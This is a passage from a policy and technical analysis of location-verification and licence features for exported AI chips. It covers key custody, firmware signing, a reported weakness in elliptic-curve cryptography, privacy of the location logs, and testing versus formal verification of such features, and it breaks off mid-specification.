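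Reviewers add little if they can't tell what they are signing. They need the source code and a build process that produces an identical file every time, so that each reviewer can compile the firmware and compare it with the vendor's version. Nvidia would have to show outsiders code that it now keeps secret, and it would probably resist this more than sharing the key.

A public log of every release is easier to introduce. The vendor would publish a fingerprint of each firmware file, and the chip would refuse any file without proof that its fingerprint is in the log. A coerced employee could still sign a special version for one customer, but not in secret. The log protects people only if somebody checks it, and its operator's signing key would also need protection.

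If owners had a veto, a chip would install firmware only when its owner agreed. Lawful owners would be much safer from a hostile update, but a smuggler would refuse every update that fixed a hole in the licence check. Letting owners delay updates instead is a reasonable compromise. A sixty-day delay would give outsiders time to examine a release and a court time to block it. The delay would be shorter for urgent fixes that several reviewers have approved.

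The best way to protect identity keys is never to keep a list of them. The chip can generate its own key during manufacture and export only the public half, which the vendor then certifies. An attacker with a laboratory might still extract one chip's key, but there would be no factory database from which to steal a million. The vendor could still certify identities that belong to no chip, so an auditor should compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the factory produced.

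### How the internet guards its root key

A widely used system for verifying web addresses already works somewhat like this. When a computer looks up an address, it can check a chain of signatures that leads back to a single root key. The nonprofit ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps that key in hardware security modules at two guarded sites in California and Virginia.

About four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a signing ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, and at least three must attend to unlock the smart cards that activate the module. ICANN publishes the script in advance and streams the event, so anyone can check that the participants followed it.

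The ceremony approves a working key instead of signing every internet address itself. Another organisation uses that key for daily signing over the next three months. A licence authority could do the same, since nobody can sign licences for a million chips by hand. It could give the working keys serial numbers instead of a second expiry date, which could stop lawful chips. A chip that had received key 8 would then reject key 7, but a smuggled chip that had never received key 8 would still accept licences signed with a stolen key 7.

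Ordinary problems have also disrupted the ceremonies. In February 2020, a jammed safe delayed one by several days. Two months later, the pandemic kept volunteers at home, so some sent their keys by post and ICANN approved nine months of signatures instead of three. Because signatures were made in advance, these disruptions were inconvenient but did not cause an outage. A chip authority could also sign offline licences in advance, but not licences that use Petrie's random nonces.

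ICANN's arrangement is weaker than threshold signing in one respect, because each site holds the complete key. One organisation runs both sites, and both are in the United States. That may be acceptable for a directory that every government wants to keep working, but a foreign buyer would expect stronger safeguards for a key that could stop its computers.

### Clipper and the doormat argument

The US government tried dividing keys between two holders with Clipper, a phone-encryption chip that the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government split a copy into two halves that were useless separately. One half went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department.

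During each call, the chip sent an access field containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could read it. Police with a wiretap order would ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's key, combine them, recover the call's key and listen.

In 1994, Matt Blaze found a weak checksum that let users block police access without compromising the two agencies that held the keys. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random access fields until the receiving chip accepted one.

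Clipper sold badly. Its algorithm was secret, civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt. By 1996 the government had given up on the chip and was promoting other forms of key escrow, the practice of leaving a copy of a key with a third party.

NVIDIA cites Clipper as proof that built-in access creates centralised vulnerabilities. Clipper is weaker technical evidence for this than the company suggests, because the flaw Blaze found exposed none of the escrowed keys. NVIDIA's claim that the backdoor undermined users' confidence is stronger. Splitting the keys between two agencies could have stopped a thief or a corrupt clerk, but it might not have stopped a president, to whom both agencies answered.

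Blaze and fourteen other computer scientists made the wider case against escrow in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), after American and British officials renewed their calls for access to encrypted messages. They argued that stored keys would become concentrated targets, and that access mechanisms would add complexity, which tends to produce security flaws. Escrow would also undo the good practice of deleting a conversation's key after use. They also asked which other governments could demand access if one could.

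The point about deleting keys is weak here, because the operational keys don't decrypt customers' data. The complexity argument applies to any mandated feature, and especially to an off-switch. The concern about concentrated targets depends on the design, because vendors already hold firmware keys that can stop their chips. A badly designed mandate would add a second target, while a good one would better protect the existing one. The question about other governments is the hardest to answer. If Washington can order a stop, Beijing could demand the same power over chips sold in China, and the vendor would find it harder to refuse because the mechanism would already exist.

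### When careful holders lost their keys

Security companies and large vendors have lost keys despite having more expertise than most regulators. In 2011, attackers emailed a malicious spreadsheet to employees of RSA, whose small tokens displayed login codes for millions of workers. The attackers then reached the secret values the tokens used to generate codes. Within months, intruders used the stolen information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and RSA offered to replace customers' tokens. The tokens had worked properly, but RSA had kept copies of their secrets. To avoid this risk, chips should generate their own secrets.

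Nvidia also had keys stolen in February 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ broke in and then published two of the company's code-signing certificates along with their private keys. Criminals soon used them to sign malware. The keys were for Windows software, not GPU firmware, and both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them because it did not enforce the expiry dates. A chip should also ignore expiry dates, to avoid accidental shutdowns, so it needs another way to reject old keys, such as a serial number that only goes up.

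In 2023, a group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read email at 22 organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department would run a chip mandate. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused a major outage, so the old key still worked in 2023.

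The most relevant case for shared control is from February 2025, when North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any keys. Bybit required several people to approve each transfer from the account. The attackers compromised a developer's computer at the company that supplied the approval software and altered what the signers saw, so they approved what looked like a routine transfer. Five firmware signers who all rely on the vendor's description of an update could make the same mistake.

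These cases show that a plan for replacing a stolen key matters as much as a plan for guarding it. They don't give a rate of theft, because nobody knows how many similar keys have stayed safe, so the 5% in the worked example is only illustrative.

### Which holder for which key

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it | Best role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Understands the firmware and can fix it quickly | Earns money from chips that are later diverted, and must obey its home government | One of two required firmware signers |
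| Government agency | Has legal authority and answers to courts and legislators | Foreign buyers fear that it will use the key as leverage | A minority of the licence shares |
| Certified third party | Has no chips to sell | Depends on the agency for its certificate, and may have weaker security than the vendor | Landmark servers and firmware review |
| International group | No single government can act alone | Needs an agreement, and its members may deadlock | Most of the licence shares |
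| Owner | Suffers from a false stop, so has every reason to object | May be the smuggler | A right to delay updates |

For a report-only feature, third parties seem the best holders of the landmark keys, as CSET recommends. Each operator should have a separate key so that a theft corrupts only that operator's results. Threshold signing would add little, because requiring two of three landmarks to agree already protects against one stolen key. The firmware key matters more, since the vendor could use it to turn a location-reporting feature into an off-switch. Joint firmware signing is therefore worth having even if no government asks for a licence.

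A licence requirement needs an international group to hold the key, and none exists. An agency could start alone and promise to share the key later, but buyers would have to trust it during the period when they had least reason to. A group of allied governments would be easier to assemble and might reassure a buyer in Japan, but probably not one in the Gulf.

### If the signature scheme itself breaks

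Sharing a key protects it only while nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

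Specialists have tried to infer which schemes are affected from the wording of an advisory the National Security Agency (NSA) published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are likely broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. Valsorda thinks that RSA, an older signature scheme, and the larger curve P-384 might serve as a stopgap. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the findings, is more pessimistic about RSA and advises assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

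The advisory alone doesn't settle this. The NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so a scheme missing from its list isn't necessarily weak (Garrett 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). The most specific report is second-hand. According to Petersson (2026, *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve, was broken, but he did not yet know the details.

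A break of this kind would make the number of key holders irrelevant, because an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key in every chip. int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, asks whether the weakness extends to FROST, a widely used threshold signature scheme built on elliptic curves, and notes that no public paper answers the question.

An attacker who could forge signatures could use fake licences to run smuggled chips and fake stop orders or firmware to halt lawful ones. Petrie's embedded blocks accept no stop orders, so a break in their signature scheme could only unlock them.

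Software companies can respond with an update. Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys from the authorities that certify websites on 15 March 2027, according to Mattke (2026), in *AI Didn't Break Post-Quantum Crypto. The NSA Is Worried About Something Else*. A chip is harder to change because the first code it runs, including the check on the firmware's signature, is often fixed at manufacture. An update could add a stronger check later during start-up, but an attacker who could forge the first signature would load firmware that lacks the stronger check. The NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing.

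Petrie's embedded blocks have this problem in an extreme form, because an elliptic-curve public key is fixed in their circuits. Petrie anticipates a mathematical break and suggests mixing in blocks that use other algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones. Some blocks could instead share a secret key with the authoriser, which avoids public-key mathematics but repeats RSA's mistake of 2011. If each of 1,000 blocks in a million chips had its own 256-bit key, the complete list would be 32 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick.

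Petrie's last resort uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must include 50 of them that the block selects at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and could forge a licence in about 2²⁵ guesses, which would take roughly a year with a one-second delay between guesses. The method is too weak to use alone, but it could keep a chip locked while the authorities looked for a better one.

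New chips should be able to check two kinds of signature based on different mathematics, and should require both for firmware. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is the obvious choice for one of them, but chips should not rely on it alone. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that research by Anthropic found no practical break in ML-DSA but left the company "somewhat less confident" in its mathematics over the long run.

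The second could be a hash-based signature, which depends only on the functions that computers already use to fingerprint files. The well-established versions require the signer to track which one-time keys have been used, because signing two messages with the same one can allow forgeries. This makes the signing key awkward to back up or share among several holders.

Shared control is possible before a threshold version of ML-DSA matures. The chip could store five public keys and require separate signatures that verify against three of them. At the highest security level, three ML-DSA signatures take up about 14 kilobytes. That is negligible compared with a firmware file, but it would be a heavy burden for Petrie's tiny security blocks, each of which needs its own licence.

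Someone could also abuse the ability to replace a scheme, since whoever installs a new public key controls the chip from then on. One safeguard is to put a spare public key of a different type in the chip at the factory and split the matching private key among people who don't hold the main key. If the main scheme fails, those people could approve a replacement, and the chip could blow a fuse to reject the old key permanently.

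Most chips already in data centres can't gain these protections. The Nvidia H100, for example, signs its attestations with P-384, which might stay secure for a while if Valsorda is right. A regulator could accept that uncertainty for a location report, because an inspector can still check the chip in person. But a forged off-switch command could stop thousands of lawful chips before anyone arrived, so no government should require an off-switch on chips whose signature scheme nobody can replace.

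## Who should be able to read the logs?

Even a feature that can only report creates records that somebody could steal or misuse. Checking the location of two million chips once a day would add about 730 million log entries a year. A typical entry would hold the chip's identity, the time, the location estimate, the firmware version and whether the check succeeded. A separate register would link each identity to an owner and an approved site.

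These log entries reveal a lot about a chip's owner, though not what the chip is computing. Suppose that 20,000 H100s answer from one network address in Malaysia. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000, so a rival who read the log would know that the owner could train a model the size of Llama 3, and roughly where. If another 5,000 chip identities appeared in April, the rival would learn of an expansion before the owner announced it. If the owner were a defence ministry, a foreign intelligence service could estimate the military's computing power. Firmware versions would show an attacker which sites had not installed a security fix.

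### What the June 2026 text would let the government collect

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of exported chips that includes each chip's location and current end user. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, export or physical security, and wouldn't need a failed check or any suspicion of smuggling to do so. The US House text doesn't define "location", so the record could hold a country or a street address.

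Supporters of the bill tend to overlook this power. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the bill preserves privacy because companies would only have to detect and report possible diversions. CAIS Action Fund says the bill does not permit government surveillance. Both claims hold for the duty to report diversions, but not for a record of chips that are where they should be.

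The text leaves Commerce to work out how the requirement would apply in countries with data-localisation laws, which require certain data to stay within their borders. The proposed rules would have to explain this and allow flexibility where local law calls for it. Commerce would also have to ask the public how companies should share information securely. A separate duty to prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks covers only the enhanced mechanisms that might come later, not the first ones.

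The text takes its confidentiality rules from the Export Control Reform Act. U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* bars the public release of information that companies submit under a reporting requirement, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. That would stop a competitor from getting the record through a freedom-of-information request.

The rules for sharing within the government are much looser. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can request the information. Commerce must share anything relevant to export enforcement with the other agencies responsible for it, and may give licensing or enforcement information to any other agency "on a case-by-case basis". The law sets no test for those cases, so an intelligence agency could ask for the whole record. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected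 Under the Export Administration Act* read an earlier law broadly, concluding that Commerce could release some of this information to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first finding that this served the national interest.

Owners would also find it hard to object, because the borrowed rules exempt export-control decisions from most of the law on administrative procedure, including the usual route for challenging an agency in court. The June text settles public access fairly well, but it permits wide sharing within the government and doesn't require Commerce to tell owners who has read their records or to delete records after any period. Commerce could fill these gaps by rule. Congress might not fill them, because the bill is moving as part of the annual defence bill, a route that R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* criticises for inhibiting debate.

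### What Nvidia already collects

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company now requires foreign neoclouds to use, collects far more than a location check needs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data collected, including each GPU's serial number and firmware version, and the server's public and private network addresses and last start time. Fleet Intelligence also repeatedly measures power use, memory use, traffic between GPUs and the activity of each chip's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models. It measures tensor core activity separately for different number formats.

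These measurements help an operator find a failing GPU, but they also give clues about what the customer is doing. Thousands of chips that work in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, are probably training a model. Chips whose load rises each morning and falls each night are more likely to be serving users. CAIS Action Fund is therefore right that companies already gather more invasive data than a location check would. This is a good argument for a check that collects only location, but a poor defence of requiring customers to install a tool that collects these measurements as well.

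The list includes no coordinates or ping timings, but it covers only what the agent collects. Nvidia's servers could still time the connection or look up the public network address. A customer who inspects the agent's published code can therefore see what the agent sends, but not everything Nvidia works out from that data and the connection.

The data goes to a portal that Nvidia hosts, although in 2025 Nvidia described the data as customer-managed. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use the tool's results in audits, but Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether the Bureau will also receive data at other times, according to Voltgrid News. Buyers may have little leverage to ask about this. One reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would promise to use the tool if that helped get its orders approved.

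The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says customers can change the period. This flexibility helps protect privacy, but a dishonest operator could choose a short period so that evidence expires before an audit. It would be better to let operators delete power and usage data after a few weeks but require them to keep location results until the next audit.

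Release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* describe a newer feature that lets customers download an inventory signed with an Nvidia certificate. An inspector can confirm that nobody has altered the file since Nvidia signed it, but not that the operator installed the agent on every machine. The notes also record a bug, since fixed, that made the inventory show duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. In a smuggling investigation, such duplicates could look like evidence that someone had copied a chip's identity.

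### When intruders used systems built for lawful access

Telephone companies have decades of experience with systems that governments require for access to sensitive information, and intruders have reached some of them.

In 2004, intruders hid software in the switches of Vodafone Greece and tapped about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Ericsson had built wiretapping functions into the switches so that operators could carry out lawful orders. Vodafone had received those functions in an upgrade but had not bought the software for managing and auditing wiretaps. The intruders' program used the functions directly and kept its activity out of the switches' logs. The program went unnoticed until early 2005, when a faulty update to it stopped some text messages from arriving.

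Vodafone removed the program within days, which warned the intruders. Investigators later found that routine deletion had destroyed visitor records and that an equipment upgrade had wiped some access logs. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006. In 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy in Athens.

The Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone networks were much larger. US officials attribute them to hackers working for the Chinese government. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. By August 2025, the FBI had counted at least 200 American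 victims and affected organisations in 80 countries.

Agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries reported that month that the hackers had mostly used known flaws in routers and other network equipment. The hackers therefore probably did not get in through the wiretap systems, and the carriers might have suffered a serious breach even without them. But those systems made the breach worse, because a foreign government could learn whom the United States was watching. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law requires carriers to secure their networks, then withdrew the ruling that November.

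A leaked chip log would do less damage than leaked private phone calls. Its most sensitive part may be the short list of chips under investigation, since a smuggler who read that list would know which routes to abandon. The list should be kept on a separate system from the routine results. The Greek case shows the danger of leaving an unused access function in place without the tools to monitor it. If an owner has no export duties, the vendor should remove the reporting software instead of switching it off.

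### Ways to reveal less

A regulator can collect less data by requesting checks less often. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau periodically ask exporters or end users to start a ping to the nearest landmark server. Monthly checks would create one-thirtieth as many log entries as daily ones, but a smuggler would have more time before anyone noticed. Other methods keep the checks frequent but hide part of the result.

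| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Who can still see it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only "inside" or "outside" | The distance, from the regulator | The landmark operator | Ready to use |
| Leave timings with the chip's operator | Past timings, from the regulator and anyone who hacks it | An auditor who asks for them | Standard cryptography, but needs new software |
| Merkle-tree log | Other entries, from someone checking one entry | Whoever stores the entries | In daily use for website certificates |
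| Group signature | Which chip replied, from the landmark operator and regulator | Whoever holds the key that reveals signers | Used at scale in Intel processors, but not for location |
| Zero-knowledge proof of location | Everything except that the chip is in an approved area, from the regulator | Usually the landmark operator | Research for location, commercial use elsewhere |

An "inside" or "outside" answer hides a chip's exact position only if the regulator cannot keep changing the region. In Malaysia, which covers about 330,000 square kilometres, seven questions that each halved the possible area would narrow the position to roughly 20 miles, which CSET considers the best accuracy a ping can achieve. The rules should therefore fix the approved regions in advance. Inside-or-outside answers also suit data-localisation laws, because a landmark inside the country could do the timing and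 send only the answer abroad.

Hiding the distance from the landmark operator is harder, because the operator times the reply. The chip could make the measurement less precise by waiting before it answers. If a reply that would have taken 1 millisecond takes 6, the operator learns only that the chip is within 900 km, which still rules out China if the landmark is in Singapore. The delay has to be secret and stay the same at each site, because the operator could remove a random delay by keeping only the fastest reply. A chip can't use the delay to fake being closer, since waiting only makes it look farther away.

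The landmark could leave timings with the chip's operator by signing each result, handing it over and deleting its own copy. The regulator would receive only a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function computes from the record. At an audit, the operator would produce the record and the inspector would check that it matched the fingerprint. Each record should include a long random number, because there are only a few thousand plausible timings and anyone with the fingerprint could otherwise try each one until they found the match. If the operator could not produce a record, the regulator would count that as a missed check.

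### A log that shows when someone has changed it

Owners and regulators both have reasons to alter the log. An owner might delete a failed check, and an official might add one. A hash-chained log makes this detectable because each entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. But to confirm that a single old entry belongs in the log, an auditor needs all the entries after it.

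A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For example, four location replies might have the fingerprints 12, 47, 30 and 81. A toy rule for combining two fingerprints is to add three times the left one to seven times the right one and keep the last two digits.

1. The first pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 47 = 365, which becomes 65.
2. The other pair gives 3 × 30 + 7 × 81 = 657, which becomes 57.
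3. Combining those results gives 3 × 65 + 7 × 57 = 594, so the root of the tree is 94.

The log's operator publishes the root, 94. To prove that the third reply is in the log, the operator shows the auditor that reply and the numbers 81 and 65. The auditor computes 57 and then 94, without seeing the other three replies. If someone had altered the third reply so that its fingerprint became 31, the root would have been 15.

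Anyone could forge entries under this toy rule, but real logs use fingerprints so long that nobody knows how to find two records that share one. The proofs stay short as the log grows. For a year's 730 million entries, an auditor would need 30 fingerprints, which take up less than a kilobyte.

Browser makers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch wrongly issued website certificates. As with those logs, a dishonest operator could show different roots to different people, so owners, landmark operators and the regulator would need to compare the roots they received. A Merkle tree also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so each chip should number its replies and each landmark should number its challenges.

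Once the retention period ends, the operator can delete a record and its random number, because only the fingerprints in the log have to be permanent. The remaining fingerprint reveals nothing useful, and the other records can still be checked against the tree.

The same kind of log should record every time an official looks up a chip, and a body that the official does not control should store the log's root. This would deter misuse by staff, but it would do little against intruders like those in Athens, who read the data without going through the software that writes the log.

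### Hiding which chip answered

With a group signature, any chip in a group can sign a reply, and the landmark can verify only that some genuine member signed it. In most versions, a separate authority holds a key that can reveal the signer. Intel built a related scheme into its processors from about 2008 so that they could be verified as genuine without being identified, and in 2025 it retired the service that used the scheme for its secure-computing feature. The scheme's use in these processors is good evidence that the method works on ordinary hardware. But it relied on elliptic curves, which may no longer be safe, and quantum-resistant versions are less mature and produce larger signatures.

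A chip's network address can also reveal its owner. If a company's 500 chips are the only ones behind an address, the landmark's operator can tell whose chip replied. Sending messages through a relay would hide the address but add delay, which would make the distance limit less useful.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator holding signed timings could use one to prove that every chip was close enough to an approved landmark, without revealing which landmark or how close. Cryptocurrencies have used general proofs of this kind for about a decade, so the mathematics is practical. Whoever runs a landmark would still see the timings it took.

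*Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) considers the more ambitious goal of proofs that reveal only as much about anyone's location as the application requires. Its examples include proving that a GPU is in a US data centre, and that a device is not in Antarctica, where a treaty bans nuclear weapons. A regulator writing rules for next year could not rely on such a system.

### Finding a missing chip needs records that someone can link

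Anonymity removes some of the evidence that makes a location check useful. Suppose an operator keeps one chip in Singapore and sends 99 to Shenzhen. If every reply is anonymous, the Singapore chip can answer 100 challenges and the landmark will count 100 chips. If someone copies a chip's key and the two copies reply from different cities, anonymous records won't show that they share an identity. A regulator also couldn't trace missing chips, which IAPS lists as one of the main uses of location data.

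Full linking, on the other hand, gives the reader of the log a history of every chip. A sensible compromise is to make replies linkable for a limited time. Each chip could attach to its replies a tag computed from its secret key and the week number, with a proof that it had computed the tag correctly. The tag would stay the same all week, so the landmark would count a chip once even if it answered 100 times. Two replies with the same tag from distant cities would expose a copied key. The following week, the tag would change in a way that only the chip could predict, so the landmark could not match the new tags to the old ones.

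Weekly tags can show that 9,998 of an owner's 10,000 chips responded, but not which two are missing. The owner knows which two, and could be required to name them within the repair period. If the owner refuses or seems to be lying, someone else needs a way to identify the missing chips.

Each reply could include the chip's encrypted identity, with the decryption key split among several holders, as for a licence key. After a failed check, three of five holders might have to agree before anyone could read an identity. This works well for a copied key, because the holders can decrypt the two suspicious replies. But silent chips send no replies to decrypt, so the holders would have to identify the 9,998 chips that answered to find the two that didn't.

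They could avoid this with a joint calculation that compares the register with the encrypted replies and reveals only the missing identities. Companies already use similar methods to compare customer lists without exchanging them. Running this calculation every week on millions of chips, among organisations that distrust each other, would be much harder.

A failed check should not immediately reveal a chip's identity, because anyone able to block a network connection can cause one, including a government that wants to know which chips are in a building. Even without interference, if 1% of 100,000 lawful chips miss a check, revealing identities immediately would expose about 1,000 of them. Waiting until the end of a repair period would cut that to about 50 if only one fault in 20 lasts longer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which warns that verification can centralise information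 and power, suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and the same rule makes sense for revealing an identity. Those who hold the identities should also publish how many they reveal each year and notify each owner once that would no longer harm an investigation.

For current US export controls, this elaborate system is probably not worth building, because exporters already tell the Bureau who is buying many of these chips. It is more urgent to keep any single database from showing where the world's AI data centres are. The organisation that keeps the register of approved sites should therefore not also run the landmark servers. The landmark operator would know each chip only by a code number, and the register would link each number to its owner.

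The register would then be a more valuable target than the pings, although most of the privacy debate is about the pings. For most chips, the register could record the location only as the approved country, while the owner kept the street address and gave it to an inspector when necessary. Someone who stole the register would still learn how many chips each owner had, but not which buildings to attack.

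Weekly tags and shared decryption would be more useful in an agreement between rival governments, neither of which would give the other a list of its chips. Both methods would also require chips that could compute the tags and keep the keys secret, even from the government that owned the chips.

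## Can testing or mathematical proof show that the feature fails safely?

Both the regulator and the chip's owner will want evidence that the safeguards described so far work. Engineers can test the feature and count its failures, or prove mathematically that its design rules out certain failures.

### What a failure-free test supports

Suppose a vendor runs a licence feature for a total of *T* chip-hours without a false trip. If false trips happen at random, at a constant rate of *λ* per chip-hour, the chance of seeing none is

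e^(−*λT*)

A rate that made this chance smaller than 5% would be hard to square with the result. The chance is exactly 5% when *λT* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is very close to 3. The test therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below

3 / *T*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the cluster target of 1.1 false trips per billion chip-hours, it requires about 2.7 billion chip-hours without a false trip, which a million chips would accumulate in nearly four months. A vendor with millions of chips in use could manage that. One false trip would raise the requirement to about 4.3 billion chip-hours, or six months for the same million chips.

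A good feature could easily fail such a trial. If its true rate of false trips were exactly on target, the vendor should expect three during the trial and would have only a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. To have a 90% chance of seeing none, the feature would need a rate about 28 times lower than the target. The regulator should therefore plan a longer trial that allows a few false trips. If a single false trip meant failure, the vendor would have a strong reason to blame it on something else.

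The calculation works only for faults that affect each chip independently. If a million chips share the same firmware, certificates and renewal service, a fault in any of those can affect them all at once, so the million chips count as a single sample. Four months without a fleet-wide outage is evidence only that the rate is below about ten outages a year. Supporting a claim of "less than one fleet-wide outage a century" would take 300 years of operation, regardless of the number of chips.

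The assumption of a constant failure rate is also wrong for anything that depends on a date. The Ericsson software behind the O2 outage would have passed any trial that ended on 5 December 2018, the day before its certificate expired. A better test is to set the clock forward on a few chips. Engineers can also unplug the renewal server, cut the power halfway through an update, or corrupt a stored licence. These tests, called fault injection, find particular faults far faster than waiting does. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many faults the testers didn't think of.

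### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

The general argument dates from 1993 and concerns aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for over a million years on average before failing, and engineers testing 10,000 copies would still expect to wait 114 years for one failure. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which each fix made a program more reliable, and found that the last bug that had to be fixed for one program to meet its target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

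Having several teams write separate versions of the program, and letting the versions vote, helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and saw far more shared failures than independence would predict.

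Testing can't establish that the versions fail independently either. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century-long test would probably still see no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

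This weakens some of the remedies for false trips. Letting Petrie's security blocks vote in groups of three protects against random manufacturing defects, but not against a mistake in the design they share. Building the renewal servers differently from one another helps, but nobody can reliably estimate how much.

Butler and Finelli's arithmetic does have an exception for systems that rarely handle an input, and most licence features are of this kind. By their figures, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that handles a single input a day needs 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such slow systems aside because flight controls are never that slow. A licence that the owner renews every 60 days is slower still. The cluster target works out at about one failure in 630,000 renewals, so a laboratory needs 1.9 million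 renewals without a failure. With 100 test chips each doing one renewal a second, that would take under six hours.

That result covers only the renewal. Voltage detectors, temperature sensors and meters work continuously, so nobody can speed up their tests in the same way. The renewal test also has to include the late, damaged and out-of-order licences that would occur in the field, because repeating one perfect renewal 1.9 million times is weak evidence of how the feature handles imperfect ones.

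Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on their own 1993 paper, which aircraft-style requirements of under one failure in a billion hours had prompted. The 1993 paper asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For a person with no other information, the chance that a system with *T* failure-free hours will survive another *t* hours is roughly

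*T* / (*T* + *t*)

so it has about an even chance of lasting as long again. Ten years without a fleet-wide outage would leave about a 9% chance of one in the eleventh year. Littlewood and Strigini considered adding other evidence, such as a record of good engineering practice. They concluded that it raises the level of reliability one can justify, but nowhere near enough to reach the most demanding targets.

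Random testing is even less reliable against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. For example, firmware might accept any licence, signed or not, if a four-byte length field holds one particular value. Trying 1.9 million random values would have about a 0.04% chance of finding that value, but someone who read the firmware could find it in an afternoon and use it on every chip. Testing would also have missed the locks in the Newag trains, since running on ordinary routes would never have triggered a condition tied to a rival's workshop.

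### How a proof can cover every input

Formal verification is a computer-checked mathematical proof that a design meets a written specification. A test tries only some inputs, while a proof covers every input that the mathematical model of the design allows. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites a finding that, of the AI-generated circuit designs that had passed every test in a standard benchmark, 44.2% failed formal verification. Chip companies test much more thoroughly than a benchmark does, so the share is presumably smaller for commercial chips.

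A short proof can cover an endless sequence of inputs by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. For a licence meter, the invariant might be that the meter's reading equals the work allowed so far minus the work done so far, and is never negative.

1. When the chip first powers on, all three numbers are zero, so the statement is true.
2. Accepting a licence adds the same amount to the meter and to the work allowed.
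3. Doing one operation takes one from the meter and adds one to the work done, and the circuit permits this only when the meter is above zero.
4. Nothing else changes any of the three numbers.

The statement therefore stays true for as long as the chip runs, regardless of the order in which licences and operations arrive. Most of the work is in proving step 4, because that requires checking the rest of the circuit.

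Software can search for such proofs automatically in small circuits. In large ones it runs into state-space explosion, which *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) identifies as a bottleneck. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states, so a circuit with 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and nobody is going to verify the whole chip soon. A mandated feature therefore needs to be small and separate enough to verify on its own.

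### A specification for a report-only feature

In words, the specification could be a single sentence: no input to the reporting unit can change the compute unit's output or timing. To make it exact, let *c* be everything sent to the compute unit, *r* everything sent to the reporting unit, and Out(*c*, *r*, *t*) the signals on the compute unit's output wires at clock tick *t*. Then for every *c*, every *t*, and any two reporting inputs *r* and *r′*,

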